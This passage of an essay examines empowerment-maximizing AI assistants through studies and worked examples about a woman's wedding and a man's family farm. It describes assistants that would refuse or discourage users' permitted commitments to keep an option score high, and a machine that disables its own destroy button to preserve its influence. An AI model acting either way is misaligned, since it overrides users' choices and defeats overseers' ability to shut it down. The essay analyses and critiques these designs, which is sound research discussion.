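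*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), a later study, used the same game without an empowerment metric. Eight people landed at the target 14 percent of the time alone and 68 percent with a copilot, but the copilot reduced their autonomy. They preferred a version that intervened selectively and rated it higher for ease of use, control and autonomy, so people may care about being in control even when they fly badly alone.

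### An assistant that finishes what is predictable

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues describe an assistant that raises effective empowerment. They tested it in the cooking game Overcooked with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair averaged 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the partner's rewards. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the empowerment assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full.

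The assistant followed its partner's lead, which is encouraging for people who want to settle, because an assistant that did the same elsewhere might help with whatever they had started. But the simulated cook never had a goal that would reduce its own influence, so the experiment couldn't show whether the assistant would have helped with one.

The empowerment coding assistant built by Ellis and colleagues writes only predictable text. In simulations on 554 programming problems, its success rate was more than twice that of the strongest rival for one of the models tested. In a user study, 18 people worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared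 with 6.2 percent of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

Ellis and colleagues used a much looser rule in the user study than in the simulations. They lowered the threshold from 80 percent to one in sixteen because people in a pilot study tended to prefer the lower one.

If an assistant applied this threshold to marriage, it would decide for the loyal spouse, who has a 1 percent chance of leaving each year, to stay for the next 275 years instead of 22. It would make even the undecided spouse's decisions for the next three years.

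In the code editor, the low threshold did little harm because people could ignore a bad suggestion, and they turned down more than nine out of ten. But if an assistant took predictable actions automatically, a daughter whom everyone expects to take over the family farm might find that the assistant had already accepted the lease. The copilot that put too much weight on empowerment kept people from landing, while this rule could commit people to a choice before they had decided.

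Newer work has not tested either problem with people who want to settle. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trains agents to seek states in which their own potential empowerment is high. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations with five outcomes each, then ranked the situations by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with goal-attainment power. The average rank correlation was only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings, even though every outcome was a possible goal and so none was irrelevant.

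### A floor instead of a target

Designers could keep the metric but give it less authority. Two examples help compare ways of doing this. A single woman in H wants to marry there. She can reach nine states within a year now, but only three once she is married. A man of her age wants to take over the family farm. He can do that or take any of eight jobs, which also makes nine outcomes, but once he has the farm he can only carry on or sell. Both people start with 3.17 bits. Marriage would leave her with 1.58 bits and the farm would leave him with 1, so an assistant that maximized the score over one year would oppose both plans.

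Heitzig and Potham give a precise version of their idea of using human power as a limit on a machine with another aim. An action is permissible only if it leaves long-term power at least as high as if today's level lasted forever. For one person, with the other parameters set to 1, the condition is

$$\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_r^{\,k}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[2^{-I_k}\right] \;\le\; \frac{2^{-I_{\text{now}}}}{1-\gamma_r},$$

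where $I_k$ is the person's power $k$ years after the action and $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor. Later gains can make up for a temporary loss, so the rule can permit an apprenticeship. It forbids helping with the wedding, because $2^{-I}$ rises from 1/9 to 1/3 and stays there. The farm fails by more.

A fixed floor of 1 bit would permit both, though the farm would only just pass. If the parents' will forbade a sale, the man would have 0 bits and the machine couldn't help him take over the farm.

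Heitzig and Potham warn that such limits may be impossible to satisfy. If the woman will marry whatever the machine does, the score falls below the level set by the first rule whether or not the machine books the hall. A designer could instead compare each action with what would happen without the machine. The machine could then book the hall for someone who would marry anyway, but it couldn't lend the train fare to someone who would otherwise miss her own wedding, because the loan would change the outcome.

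A floor on the user's empowerment score treats all goals alike, but somebody has to decide how high to set it, and the assistant needs another aim once the score is above the floor. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant could then infer what the user wants and help them get it, but empowerment was meant to avoid that inference.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a use that gives the score even less authority, as a measurement of how much power the users of a deployed system retain. Let $\bar P$ be the share of people who attain the goal they are pursuing, and $q$ the share who would attain a goal by chance. If all the goals are equally common, outcomes reveal at least

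$$\bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{q} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}$$

bits about what people were trying to do. Suppose each user wants to live in one of eight towns and 93 percent succeed. Chance would give one in eight, so the result is 2.44 bits out of a possible 3. Someone who tries to stay at home and manages it counts as a success, just like someone who moves away.

But the monitor needs a record of what each person was trying to do. The figure can also mislead, because it would be 0.19 bits if nobody ever reached the town they wanted. An operator would have to check that people succeeded more often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't recommend training a system to raise the figure.

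### Maximizing less

Heitzig and Potham don't want their machine always to take the action with the highest score. They have it choose actions at random, with probabilities that favor higher scores:

$$\pi_r(a) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q_r(a)},$$

where $Q_r(a)$ is the long-term power, in bits, that the machine expects after action $a$, and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly it maximizes. They call this soft maximization. It is meant to limit the damage when the world model is wrong or the metric misses some important aspect of power.

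The table shows how likely the assistant is to help with the plan, assuming that it can either help or leave the person as they are, and that the effect on the person's power is permanent.

| Strength of maximization ($\beta_r$) | Helps with the wedding | Helps with the farm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 18% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.05% |

At best, the machine is as likely to help with the wedding as not. At $\beta_r = 1$, its chance of helping falls from 25 to 10 percent if it has three equally good ways to avoid helping instead of one. Soft maximization stays neutral between goals, so it can't correct a score that favors the wrong action. It would suit a user with no firm plans better than either of these two.

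Du and colleagues' small weight on empowerment worked better because the copilot also had another goal. A reward for helping with weddings could outweigh the lost bits of empowerment in the same way, but the designer would then be deciding how much weddings are worth.

### Asking once and then obeying

An assistant could also do what it is told after checking that the person means it. Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 8 describes a machine that will carry out one of two orders once the person has given the same order $k$ times in a row. If the answers don't match, the process starts again. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and a discount factor of $\gamma_h$, the person's capability for either goal is

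$$C_k = \frac{\gamma_h^k (1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\right)}.$$

In the earlier example, with an error rate of 10 percent and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 0.891 if the machine obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice. The first question catches most mistakes, and a second would lose more through delay than it gained by catching others. If the person made mistakes 30 percent of the time, the machine would ask twice.

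Under this rule, the assistant would ask the woman whether she was sure and then book the wedding. It would do the same for the man with the farm, and for either of them if they later wanted to leave. But the proposition assumes that the machine has bound itself to obey and gives weight only to the person's present power. A machine that also gave weight to later years, and could rule out the wedding from the start, might well do so.

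Suppose the woman has a chance $m$ of marrying in any year in which the machine would let her, and that she would never separate. If the machine rules out marriage, she can reach eight states every year. If it permits marriage, she can reach nine while she is single and three once she is married. Minimizing the same discounted sum as before, the machine permits the wedding only if

$$\gamma_r < \frac{1}{1+15m}.$$

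If the robot's discount factor is 0.9, her chance of marrying would have to be below about 0.7 percent a year. For the farm, the 15 becomes 27 and the limit falls to 0.4 percent. The robot would offer these options only to people who were very unlikely to take them.

This is also why Heitzig and Potham's machine would withhold the means of self-harm from people who might use them. The machine counts harm as a loss of later power, so it would put a wedding that lowers the score in the same category.

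If the woman is free to separate, a human planning horizon of three years or more removes the problem. Ignoring delay, she can reach 16 states whether or not she marries, but only eight if the machine rules marriage out. The machine would therefore permit the wedding whatever its own discount factor. If she couldn't separate, a machine with a discount factor of 0.9 would still refuse once her chance of marrying exceeded about 2 percent a year. For binding commitments, designers would have to add a separate rule that the machine obey orders even when the score favors refusing.

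Asking for confirmation also guards only against slips, because the formula depends on each repetition giving the person a new chance to get it right. A man whose mother is pressing him to take the farm will confirm as often as the assistant asks.

The assistant may be a source of pressure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. If the assistant has spent weeks arguing for or against the farm, the man's "yes" is weak evidence of what he would have chosen without its influence. The paper suggests that assistants could check in with users periodically, which might reveal a change of mind that asking again the same day would miss.

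### Protecting the way out

An assistant could help people enter a commitment, rather than discourage them, and make sure that they could leave. It might book the woman's wedding and also help her keep some savings in her own name. For the man, it might arrange the transfer of the farm and ask his parents not to include a ban on selling it.

If an assistant guided only by the score could either prevent a commitment or keep it possible to leave later, but not both, it would prevent the commitment. Preventing the wedding preserves 1.58 bits, while keeping separation possible afterward preserves only 0.58. For the farm, the figures are 2.17 bits and 1 bit. Designers would therefore have to add a separate rule to protect the user's ability to leave.

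That rule is no longer neutral between outcomes, because it ranks the ability to leave above every other option the person might lose. It suits people who want to settle but might change their minds, but not those who want a vow that can't be undone.

A person might also want to leave the assistant behind, perhaps to join a religious order that lives without such machines. In Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10, a machine that controls whether its own pause and destroy buttons work will usually let people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would permanently remove the power its help provides. In their numerical example, that help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100. The machine enables the pause button if the chance that the person will press it at any step is below about one in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it.

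So a woman about to join the order could switch the machine off for an afternoon, but it would resist if she tried to get rid of it for good. Her right to dismiss it would also need a separate rule. Heitzig and Potham do suggest a partial remedy for dependence. They would have the machine assume that it might break down at any time, which would give it a reason to prepare people to manage without it.

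### Learning what the person wants

Weighting goals by how likely they are gives up neutrality, but Heitzig and Potham see it as a middle course between their approach and one that infers goals. The machine would start with no information about a person's goals and update the weights as it observed that person.

Suppose the woman might want to live single in any of the eight towns or to be married in H, and let $w$ be the probability that she wants the marriage. With a human discount factor of 0.9 and Heitzig and Potham's preferred exponent of 2, the weighted sums are

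$$0.81w + 0.834(1-w) \quad\text{if she is single},$$
$$w + 0.675(1-w) \quad\text{if she is married and can separate}.$$

The single woman could reach her other goals sooner, but a married woman who wanted the marriage would already have it. The machine therefore favors the wedding once $w$ exceeds 45 percent, or 81 percent if she can't separate. For the farm, the thresholds are 48 percent if the man can sell and 81 percent if he can't.

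With equal weights, $w$ starts at one in nine. Suppose she looks at wedding venues, which she is ten times as likely to do if she wants to marry as if she doesn't. That raises $w$ to 56 percent, enough for a marriage she could leave. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 93 percent, enough even for a marriage she couldn't leave.

This calculation depends heavily on how much the machine discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a binding marriage would require $w$ to exceed 98 percent. Without discounting, being able to marry would count as much as being married, so even a machine that was certain she wanted the wedding would have no reason to prefer it to a permanent engagement. Learned weights indicate which options matter, but they don't by themselves give the machine a reason to let anyone use one.

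An assistant that infers goals can also be wrong about a particular person. In one of Du and colleagues' simulations, an assistant could move four blocks that surrounded a person. When the assistant inferred the person's goal from a list of two that included the right one, the person always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When the right goal was missing from the list, the success rate fell to 55 percent. With the empowerment assistant, the person always succeeded but took 4.8 steps on average.

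Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the person's true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal. Du and colleagues point out that an assistant that switched to empowerment would have moved the block off the goal, because that gives the person more places to go. Similarly, an assistant that wrongly concluded that the man wanted a job in town might rent his farm to a tenant. If he then waited at home, an assistant that fell back on counting his options could make the farm available to him again, along with much that he didn't want.

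Heitzig and Potham would let designers adjust how quickly the machine learns about goals and how quickly it unlearns. Neither fast nor slow unlearning is safe for everyone who has settled. An ordinary year of marriage may provide fewer signs of what a woman wants than the months before her wedding. If the machine unlearned quickly, $w$ could drift back toward one in nine, and once it fell below 45 percent the machine would again rate single life higher. If it unlearned slowly, a woman whose husband had become violent would have to give it a lot of evidence before it stopped treating the marriage as what she wanted.
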